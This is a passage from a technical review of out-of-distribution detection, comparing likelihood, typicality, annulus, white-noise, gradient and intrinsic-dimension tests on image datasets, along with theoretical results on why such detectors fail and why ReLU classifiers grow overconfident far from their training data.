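| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
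| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test solves the problem's best-known case when it is given ten house numbers at a time. But this is weak evidence for the typical-set explanation, because the test works whenever two sources have different average likelihoods, whatever the reason. An ordinary t-test comparing averages did about as well on house numbers, with 44%, 100% and 100%. Bomatter and colleagues note that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the problem to errors in the learned models instead, and Le Lan and Dinh object that typicality, like density, depends on how one records the data.

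### Sources that no batch size reveals

The PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, so larger batches didn't help. The model still contained usable information, because a slower method that compared how the likelihood responds to changes in each pixel caught every batch of ten letters.

The test also failed on CIFAR-100. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues say this is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. But the exception in their proof covers the opposite case, in which the typical set of the unfamiliar source lies inside the model's. It seems more likely that the two collections have similar average likelihoods.

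Glow did even worse when trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The likelihoods of faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value, and the CIFAR pictures had a smaller gap than held-out faces. No threshold could reliably flag the CIFAR pictures without also flagging faces. The likelihoods overlapped less in the other two types of model, so the failure depends on the model as well as the pictures.

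The average number of bits for data from a source q is H(q) + KL(q‖p), the source's entropy plus a penalty for using the wrong model p. If this sum equals the training average, the test misses q at any batch size. This can happen even with a simpler source, because the penalty can offset its lower entropy. House numbers had an estimated penalty of 0.33 bits per dimension. If the penalty had been about 1.33, the test could not have distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs, although they would have fitted the model much worse.

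### Judging one input

People overseeing a model often have to judge a single input. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) describes an internet service that answers anonymous users, where each user's inputs come from a different source and a user might send only one. Pooling inputs from many users doesn't solve this, because it dilutes the unfamiliar ones. One picture of a house number among 24 CIFAR-10 photographs shifts the batch's average by only about 0.04 bits per dimension, half the difference between CIFAR-10's own training and test pictures.

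At M = 1, the test becomes a two-sided likelihood test, which flags any input whose likelihood is far above or far below the usual value. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the median, and Bomatter and colleagues measured it from the training average. The table compares their AUROCs with those of Bishop's one-sided rule.

| Model | Tested by | Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | One-sided | Two-sided |
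|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| PixelCNN++ | Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |
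| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |

The two-sided test corrects the worst reversals, but it does slightly worse than the one-sided rule wherever that rule was already somewhat useful. With the flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10, it was worse than chance at detecting faces. The faces' likelihoods cluster near the middle of CIFAR-10's wide range, so the test rates faces as more typical of CIFAR-10 than many CIFAR-10 photographs. When the test ranked CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers together, the inputs it rated most unusual were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds.

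### Distance from the shell

Choi and colleagues had tried a more literal version of the idea a year earlier. Since a flow's latent numbers should follow a standard Gaussian, those of familiar pictures should lie near the shell at radius 55.4. Their annulus test flags pictures whose latent numbers lie far from that shell. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.075 for raw likelihood to 0.744, but lowered it from 0.756 to 0.229 on faces and from 0.938 to 0.123 on small ImageNet pictures.

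One reason is that the familiar pictures weren't on the shell either. Glow placed CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces at average radii between 42 and 54. Another is that the annulus test ignores the volume term of the flow's likelihood. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, point out that distance in latent space measures typicality only if the flow preserves volume. Moving a picture from the shell to the exact centre would raise its log-density in latent space by at most 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. The house numbers in the 2018 experiment led by 1.075 bits per dimension, so their latent position can't account for the whole lead.

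Better training can bring familiar pictures closer to the shell. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) added slightly shifted and mirrored copies of CIFAR-10 images to Glow's training data, and its latent radii were then close to 55.4. The same test then detected faces with an AUROC of 0.849.

A single distance still discards most of the information. In five dimensions, the point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) lies exactly on the shell, although one coordinate is suspiciously large and the others are all zero. Osada and colleagues found this problem with adversarial images, which are photographs altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. When they split the latent numbers into two groups, each group deviated from its usual length, but the deviations cancelled in the total. The annulus test had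 an AUROC of 0.511 on these images, while a test that mapped the latent numbers back to a picture and measured the error reached 0.950. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise criticizes typicality tests and several other corrections to likelihood because they all reduce what the model has learned to one or a few numbers.

Choi and colleagues also doubted that typicality was the right explanation. They trained five Glow models and scored each picture by its average log-likelihood minus the variance across the five, which is called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). In a simple Gaussian example, WAIC is highest at the centre, as likelihood is, so a high WAIC shouldn't indicate that a point is typical. Yet WAIC detected house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00 and faces with 0.997. They concluded that it was "premature" to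 treat typicality as the sole reason for the reversal.

That result has not held up well. Nalisnick and colleagues tried to reproduce it with five Glow models, but the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher. Bomatter and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.332 on house numbers with five flow-matching models, because the variance was about the same for familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The radii are a stronger reason for doubt, because if the kind of pictures a model was trained on fall outside its typical set, falling outside the set can't be a reliable sign of novelty.

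### Looking for leftover structure

Wang and colleagues defended the typical-set explanation and argued that the annulus test is too strict. The test requires a model that turns familiar pictures into perfectly independent numbers, which may be far harder than generating convincing pictures. They proposed checking a weaker property. When a model such as PixelCNN++ predicts the pixels of a familiar picture, its errors should be uncorrelated, like white noise. On unfamiliar pictures, the model fails to predict some of the structure, which remains in the errors. For example, the outline of a face is more visible in the errors of a model trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of a model trained on faces.

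They measure the leftover structure with the Box–Pierce statistic:

Q = d × Σ ρₗ²

Here ρₗ is the correlation between errors l places apart, and the sum runs over L chosen distances. If the errors are independent draws from a bell curve, Q/L is close to 1. A single real correlation ρ raises it to at least dρ²/L, so with 3,072 values and ten distances, a correlation of 0.1 is enough to triple it. The test can also catch inputs that lie exactly on the shell. Suppose two errors form a random point on a circle of radius √2, and the same pair repeats through the whole picture. The average squared error is exactly 1, as typicality requires, but the repetition makes the errors very strongly correlated.

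With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.83 on house numbers and 0.97 on faces, better than the two-sided test on both. Wang and colleagues argue that the models therefore contain the information needed to recognise these pictures as novel, and that raw likelihood is the wrong way to extract it.

Wang and colleagues offer two further arguments for typicality. First, a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 shows the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.02 on house numbers, so the cause needn't be specific to deep networks. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so the reversal could come from a bad fit instead of typicality. Second, they ran an experiment with a known source, a variational autoencoder, and made outliers by setting half of its latent code to zero. These outliers were *more* likely than ordinary samples under the source's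 own (approximate) densities, and a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 samples also gave them higher likelihoods. So a high likelihood for an outlier can be correct. Whether house numbers are such a case remains open, since the researchers designed these outliers to have high density.

The white-noise test succeeds partly by detecting differences in texture. Combined with the plain Gaussian, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.95, although such a simple model can hardly represent objects like horses or lorries. When Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 categories that don't overlap with it, the test had an AUROC of only 0.58 with PixelCNN++, against 0.49 for raw likelihood. It reached 0.84 when they applied it to what a variational autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But on generated pictures that differed mainly in content, no test was consistently best. Wang and colleagues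 suggest designing tests for particular problems, using what is known about the likely outliers.

Bomatter and colleagues recently applied a similar idea to flow matching. They convert one picture into 3,072 latent numbers and treat these as a batch of draws from a single bell curve. One statistic checks whether the numbers have the right distribution, and another checks for correlations between them. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946 but faces with only 0.671. Large plain backgrounds leave visible patches in the latent numbers, so the method also tends to flag ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with such backgrounds.

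### Ensembles and gradients

The typical set of a learned model can be much larger than that of the data. Laine and Tomlin showed this with 100-dimensional artificial data drawn from 20 well-separated clusters. They trained five models with the right mathematical form, but each model used only about 12 of its 20 components and so put probability into the empty space between clusters. Each model's typical set contained 93% to 96% of the real data. But only 34% to 43% of the models' own samples were typical of the true source, so a test based on one model would accept many inputs that it should flag.

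Laine and Tomlin propose accepting an input only if it is typical for all five models, which tend to make different mistakes. Of the generated samples that passed, 94.8% were typical of the true source, and the combined test still accepted 96.6% of the real data. They prove that suitable ensembles exist but didn't try the method on real images.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) proposed a score based on how fast the density changes around an input. The score, called approximate mass, is the negative length of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input. The reasoning was that a dense point outside the typical set must sit on a narrow spike, where the density changes rapidly. The standard Gaussian is a counterexample. The gradient of its log density has length ‖x‖, which is zero at the centre and about 55 on the shell, so the centre gets the highest score and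 counts as the most familiar point. The paper itself reports that the score is unreliable for models with computable likelihoods.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, combined the gradient with the likelihood by measuring how many standard deviations each was from its training average and adding the two distances. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and changed contrast. With Glow, the average AUROC was 0.577 for likelihood, 0.416 for the gradient and 0.693 for the combination. Likelihood detected noise but missed blur, while the gradient did the reverse. Some of the gain may come from flagging deviations in both directions, which the separate scores didn't do.

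Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, instead divide the squared length of the gradient by the curvature of the log-density, which a diffusion model can estimate cheaply:

T(x) = ‖gradient‖² / curvature

For the standard Gaussian, this equals ‖x‖²/d, which is 0 at the centre and about 1 on the shell, so it does distinguish the two. In a test with simulated humanoid robots, T stayed near 1 for movements from the model's training task and was higher and more scattered for another task. But the usual value of T varies between datasets and models, so Barkley and colleagues first record its distribution on familiar data and flag values that are rare there. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same ratio to the internal features of large pretrained models instead of pixels. The original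 2019 definition is also still used. *LACToS* (2026) adapts typicality to find unfamiliar regions of a picture, and others have applied it to language-model prompts.

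## What proofs say any novelty test can and cannot do

Every test described so far catches some unfamiliar pictures and misses others. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that any test that scores one input at a time misses some kinds of unfamiliar input, even with a perfect model of the familiar source. Their work and several related results are also relevant to whether image models are wrong to give house numbers such high likelihoods.

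### Blind spots of single-input tests

Suppose a familiar source produces picture A with probability 0.4 and pictures B, C and D with probability 0.2 each. An unfamiliar source produces A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. A detector scores each picture by its exact probability under the familiar source. Pictures from either source then score 0.4 40% of the time and 0.2 the other 60%, so every threshold flags the same share of both, and the AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test does no better, because it computes its score from the same probabilities.

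B, C and D form a level set, a group of inputs with the same score, and the unfamiliar source puts all of that set's probability on B. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar source for any score by shifting probability between inputs that share a score, which leaves the frequency of each score unchanged. This only requires that some inputs share a score, which is hard to avoid when a test reduces 3,072 numbers to one. In their continuous example, the familiar source is a two-dimensional Gaussian, and the unfamiliar source moves each sample onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The line would be obvious in a plot, but the samples' densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution as before.

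The theorem covers only single inputs. In a run of 20 inputs, the absence of C and D would stand out, because the familiar source would omit both with a probability of only about 0.00004. The theorem also doesn't show that house numbers, or any other natural collection, would go undetected. Each unfamiliar source in the proof evades one particular score, and another score might detect it. But the theorem rules out a score that works for every possible unfamiliar source, so Zhang and colleagues want researchers to specify which unfamiliar sources matter before they compare detectors.

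### When the sources overlap

Two sources overlap if the unfamiliar one sometimes produces inputs that the familiar one could also have produced. No novelty test can be perfect if the sources overlap, because the same input can come from either one.

When the familiar and unfamiliar sources can produce the same pictures, a wrong model of the familiar source can detect novelty better than the true one. Suppose the familiar source produces picture A 60% of the time and picture B 40% of the time, while the unfamiliar source produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. A detector that uses the familiar source's true probabilities rates A as more familiar and has an AUROC of 0.35. A detector whose model wrongly rates B as more likely has an AUROC of 0.65, the best possible here. In general, the best score is p/q, where p is the familiar source's density and q is the unfamiliar source's. This follows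 from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about choosing between two known sources. A model with a density proportional to p/q would describe the familiar source badly but detect this unfamiliar source as well as any test can.

Li and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs lie to the right. The model that best describes the familiar inputs is a curve also centred on 0, but moving that curve further left improves detection of the unfamiliar ones.

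Zhang and colleagues showed this by treating a trained Glow model as the true source, so they knew its density exactly. They trained a smaller Glow model on 40,000 of its samples and deliberately stopped training early. The smaller model fitted the source's samples worse than the source model did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was better at separating them from celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). This confirms that the best-fitting model need not be the best detector, though the gain is small and comes from one pair of datasets.

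### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue against the typical-set explanation, according to which house numbers have high density under the source of CIFAR-10 photographs but occupy so little space that the source almost never produces one. The two sources would then overlap, perfect detection would be impossible, and a worse model might detect better. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible because they wouldn't expect the CIFAR-10 source to produce a house number even in infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any model that gives them a high density has made an estimation error.

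This argument depends on an intuition about photographs. Imperfect detection isn't absurd, and Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the sources overlap.

They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. Take 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Replacing one of the 75-heads sequences in the typical set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify excluding the all-heads sequence. People would probably still find 100 heads suspicious, but that is because they assume the unfamiliar source could plausibly be a double-headed coin.

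The strongest part of their case is a calculation of how small the error can be. Suppose the familiar source chooses evenly among N pictures and never produces any of M others. A model moves a share ε of its probability from the first group to the second and spreads it evenly. Each unfamiliar picture becomes more likely than each familiar one when

ε > M / (N + M)

If a model spreads its probability evenly over a million familiar pictures, moving 1% of it evenly to 10,000 unfamiliar ones makes each unfamiliar picture slightly more likely than each familiar one. The average log-likelihood of the familiar pictures falls by only 0.01 nats, from −13.8155 to −13.8255. With 100 unfamiliar pictures, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by only 0.0001 nats.

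The 2018 experiments allow a rough estimate for a real model. Glow's mismatch penalty on house numbers was about 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per picture. This suggests that the CIFAR-10 model gives all house numbers combined no more than about 2 to the power −1,020, or 10^−307, of its probability. It would never generate one, and removing that probability would not measurably change its likelihoods for photographs. Likelihood on held-out photographs is therefore a poor check for this kind of error. Li and colleagues found that the models with the lowest test likelihoods are bad at detecting novel inputs, but that detection doesn't improve steadily as test likelihood rises.

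Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to give clothing high likelihoods and digits low ones. Its AUROC on digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The model can therefore represent a good solution, but Zhang and colleagues had to train it on digits to get one. The same was true of a flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained in a similar way.

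Estimation error can also explain why the typicality test succeeds with house numbers, because the test flags pictures that a model gives too *high* a likelihood.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the density rule and the typicality test can fail even if the model is perfect. Their starting point is that whether an input is an anomaly shouldn't depend on how we record it. If we convert the data to another format and can convert it back without loss, a perfect detector should flag the same inputs. But conversion changes densities:

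new density = old density / |f′(x)|

Here f is the conversion and f′(x) is how much f stretches the scale near x. Stretching spreads the probability out, which lowers the density.

Suppose a familiar source produces numbers between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so larger numbers are more common. Bishop's rule, set to flag the 5% of familiar inputs with the lowest density, flags numbers below 0.22. The table shows the effect of recording x² or x⁴ instead of x.

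| Recorded number | Density when x = 0.1 | Density when x = 0.9 | The 5% with lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | none stands out |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.97 |

Recording x² makes the density the same everywhere, so the density rule cannot distinguish between inputs. The typicality test passes every input, since each one has exactly the average log-density. Recording x⁴ reverses the order of the densities, so the density rule now flags the largest numbers. The source is the same in each case, and the detector uses the exact density.

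The cumulative distribution function flattens the density by converting each number to the probability of getting a smaller one. Le Lan and Dinh use a many-dimensional version that flattens any strictly positive density on a region without gaps or dents. They also prove that some conversion can produce any desired ranking, as long as the desired scores are continuous and stay above some fixed positive number. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can even leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of one ordinary point and one anomaly.

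The proofs show that a detector based on density alone depends on the data format, so the choice of format has to be justified. They don't show that ordinary pixel values are a bad choice, since nobody chooses pixel formats to fool a detector. One remedy is to use the ratio of two densities, because converting the data to another format changes both by the same factor, which cancels. The second density requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Bishop's rule already contains such a guess, since it amounts to a ratio whose second density is uniform.

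Zhang and colleagues reply that conversion can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. If the familiar source never produces house numbers, a perfect model gives them zero density in every format. Le Lan and Dinh assume instead that the density is positive everywhere. They point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the photographs would make it so, and they doubt that the sources are completely separate. But with faint noise, the density of a house number would still be extremely close to zero in pixel coordinates, so a perfect model would rank it far below photographs. Only a very contrived conversion would reverse that order.

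The argument also doesn't carry over directly to language models. A language model gives each sequence of tokens a probability instead of a density, and relabelling the sequences doesn't change their probabilities. PixelCNN models also assign probabilities, to images with whole-number pixel values, and they show the same reversal as flows. So a bad choice of coordinates can't be the general cause.

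Discrete models have a related problem, because someone must decide which outcomes count as different. Le Lan and Dinh mention the choice of tokens and even of language. In an example from Li and colleagues, dogs come in 100 times as many breeds as cats, so a model that learns the frequency of each breed can treat any dog as 100 times as unusual as any cat. This difference doesn't help detect pictures that show neither animal.

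### Entropy with a perfect model

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer another reason why a perfect model might fail. Their argument starts from the split of the average number of bits into a source's entropy and a mismatch penalty. On the familiar source P, a perfect model has no penalty, so data from an unfamiliar source Q get the higher average likelihood if

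H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem extend the result from averages to individual pictures. Let μ be the average amount by which an unfamiliar picture's log-likelihood exceeds a familiar one's, and σ the standard deviation of that difference. If μ is positive, a random unfamiliar picture has a higher log-likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For example, if μ were 3,300 bits and σ were 1,100 bits, the probability would be at least 8/9, or about 89%.

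Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood removes H(Q) from the average. This may be why corrections such as subtracting the compressed file size often work on the well-known pairs of datasets.

The argument for a perfect model again requires overlap. If the familiar source never produces house numbers, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and a perfect model would give them an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Real models don't, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. With an imperfect model, the same formula works without overlap, but it then describes the effect of the model's error without explaining why the error occurs.

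*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tested the role of entropy by adding noise to images of house numbers. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces, the AUROC rose steadily and approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. This fits the entropy explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because noise also increases the mismatch penalty. A model trained on clean images fits noisy ones badly. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound that leaves this penalty out.

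A further experiment replaced each picture with pure noise. The noise was stronger for pictures that resembled the training data less, as measured by a separate, pretrained network. Detection worked about as well as when the noise was added to the picture. Here the pretrained network detected the unfamiliar pictures, and the flow only measured the noise's strength.

### High density in a thin region

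*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign a high density to pictures it never generates. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a thin enough region can have a very high density and almost no probability.

Their example is a three-dimensional model with two parts. The familiar part is a sheet, wide in two directions and thin in the third. The unfamiliar part is a thread, wide in only one direction. If the wide directions have width 1, the thin ones have width 0.001 and the thread has 1% of the probability, the thread's peak density is still about ten times the sheet's, because its probability is concentrated in a volume 1,000 times smaller.

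Each further dimension the thread lacks increases its density again. If the thread had 100 fewer dimensions than the sheet, and the wide directions were only ten times as wide as the thin ones, the missing dimensions would multiply its density by 10^100. The thread could then have 10^−90 of the probability and still be ten billion times as dense as the sheet.

The number of directions in which a model's probability extends around a point is the point's local intrinsic dimension, which is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. Simple pictures tend to have a low local intrinsic dimension because they have fewer ways to vary. This also explains why the opposite swap works. Photographs occupy a large volume, so if a model trained on house numbers gave them a high density, they would have a lot of probability and the model would start generating them.

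For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the latent numbers noticeably changes the picture. They use only the training data to decide what counts as noticeable. Their detector flags a picture if either its likelihood or its local intrinsic dimension falls below its own threshold. The table gives AUROCs for likelihood alone and for the two thresholds together.

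| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The two thresholds fix the famous reversals without worsening detection in the opposite swap, whereas subtracting the file size often worsens it. But the AUROCs are optimistic, because for each false positive rate Kamkari and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar pictures in that particular test. Someone running the detector would have to choose one pair in advance. The reported result also can't be worse than likelihood alone, because one of the available pairs ignores the dimension. Faces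 remain hard to detect, which suggests the method mainly helps when the unfamiliar pictures are much simpler than the familiar ones.

### When detection is learnable

A proof that no test works against every source leaves open which assumptions would be enough for a test to work. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call detection learnable if some algorithm's performance approaches that of the best detector in its class as the training data grow. The same guarantee must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration, although the algorithm trains only on familiar data.

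Except in trivial cases, novelty detection isn't learnable if familiar and novel inputs can come from any pair of sources. Overlap between the two sources is one obstacle, but detection can also be unlearnable when they are separate. For detectors based on standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable across all pairs of separate sources if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but no training set could cover a meaningful share of all possible pictures.

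The prospects for detection are better if there are only a few possible familiar sources. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar source, one detector is close to optimal against every unfamiliar source that might be paired with it. Whether such a detector exists depends on which unfamiliar sources are allowed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also covers AUROC, with similar impossibility results.

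*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result and disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. The counterexample uses detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. An algorithm still has infinitely many candidates for the exception, however many familiar numbers it sees. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all separate sources. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from never flagging anything.

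They also prove that detection is learnable under some natural conditions. If the two sources are always at least a known distance apart, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example. If the sources merely don't overlap, but the density of familiar data changes no faster than a known limit, a detector can estimate that density and accept the regions where it is high enough. This is close to Bishop's rule, so that rule has a guarantee under the right assumptions.

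But the guarantee may require an enormous amount of data. In d dimensions, halving the distance between the sources can multiply the number of examples needed to cover the same region by 2^d. The distance condition also fits some tests much better than others. Fang and colleagues count CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits as a case where the sources are far apart, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a near case, where the sources may overlap and detection may not be learnable.

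### Which explanations fit together

| Explanation | Must the true sources overlap? | Does it cover probabilities as well as densities? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical set | Yes | Yes | Familiar pictures often miss the model's typical set |
| Estimation error | No | Yes | Doesn't say which pictures will benefit |
| Coordinates | Yes | Not directly | Predicts no particular direction |
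| Entropy | Only if the model is perfect | Yes | Entropy of pictures is hard to measure |
| Thin regions | No | Only by analogy | Methods of estimating dimension disagree |

The explanations based on estimation error, entropy and thin regions are compatible, and the rough estimate for Glow fits all three. House numbers have lower entropy than photographs and occupy a tiny volume, so a model that wrongly gives them only 10^−307 of its probability can still give each one a very high density. These explanations don't cover why the misplaced probability ends up on house numbers in particular. The finding that flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours explains this, because such prediction works even better on smooth pictures such as house numbers.

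Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the sources probably don't overlap, but they reject poor fit as the cause of the reversal. They found that models often give their own generated pictures lower likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. A model's density is exactly right for its own samples, so a perfect density doesn't prevent the reversal. But in many of these cases the generated pictures also had lower likelihoods than the familiar photographs, which wouldn't happen if the model matched the source of the photographs, so the finding is also evidence of poor fit. It also doesn't hold for every model. The Glow model that Zhang and colleagues used as a source gave its own samples higher likelihoods than celebrity faces in 96% of pairs.

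The typicality and estimation-error explanations disagree about whether the true source gives house numbers any density. No realistic number of photographs could distinguish a true probability of zero from one of 10^−307. Better models haven't settled the question either. Flow matching still has an AUROC of only about 0.1 on house numbers, but an error as small as 10^−307 could easily remain after large improvements in fit. A more decisive experiment would use an artificial source with a known density that is low for some simple pictures. If models trained on its samples still rated those pictures as more likely, estimation error would be the cause. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a known source doesn't settle this, because they designed its outliers to have high density.

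Data other than images offer another way to separate the explanations. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a flow model on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Likelihood alone had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared. They counted a reversal only if most of the other methods did better by a clear margin, so a dataset with an AUROC below 0.5 didn't count when the other methods also did poorly.

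Coordinates can mislead a detector even in one dimension, but these results suggest that ordinary formats seldom do so in practice. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and pictures to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. The typical-set explanation relies on the number of dimensions and the neighbouring-pixel explanation on the correlations, so tables with thousands of weakly correlated columns would help to tell them apart.

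## Why classifiers are confident about things they have never seen

A classifier's confidence is its largest softmax probability. Most explanations for misleading likelihoods concern densities, and confidence isn't a density, so its failures need a separate explanation. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging low-confidence inputs as a baseline for detecting both wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that classifiers' calibration got worse as pictures became more corrupted. A confidence of 95% is therefore less reliable on a badly corrupted picture than on a clean one.

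*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured how confident a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was about unfamiliar pictures. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass a confidence threshold set to let 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures through.

| Pictures | Average confidence | AUROC | Share missed |
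|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test set | 94.9% | – | – |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 0.850 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.856 | 71.5% |
| Smoothed random noise | 82.5% | 0.827 | 81.8% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 0.035 | 100% |

The classifier was less confident on average about unfamiliar natural pictures, so confidence doesn't show the reversal that likelihood does. On house numbers, confidence has an AUROC of 0.85, far above the roughly 0.06 for a Glow model's likelihood. But the scores overlap so much that more than three quarters of the house numbers would get past the detector. For the last row, Hein and colleagues altered the noise to make the classifier as confident as possible, and the altered images still looked nothing like CIFAR-10 pictures.

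### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move further from the training data. These networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged (on) and replace negative numbers with zero (off). While the same units stay on, the network is a linear function, so each class score changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. The possible on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. A straight line can't leave such a region and come back, so a line heading outwards must eventually enter a region it never leaves.

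From that point on, the score of class k at distance t is

scoreₖ = vₖ × t + aₖ

where the rate vₖ and the offset aₖ no longer change. The class with the highest rate pulls steadily away from the others.

Suppose the gap between a classifier's scores for two classes, cat and dog, grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). At distance 2 the gap is 1 and confidence is 73%. At distance 20 the gap is 10 and confidence is 99.995%, even though the classifier has no data there and is extending a trend. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides all the scores by a constant, but confidence still approaches 100% at greater distances. If the constant is 10, confidence reaches 99.995% at distance 200.

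The theorem applies to networks made of piecewise linear parts, including standard convolutional and residual networks with ReLU units. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, a condition that a trained network would almost always meet. The result holds for almost every direction, provided the input can grow without limit.

Pictures don't meet that last condition, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a constant until the CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median constant was 8.1, which put most pixel values outside the valid range. When they cut those values back to the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures. Scaling noise can therefore produce valid pictures that fool a classifier, but it doesn't explain errors on natural pictures. House numbers have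 about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures and less variance, so they aren't far away in the theorem's sense.

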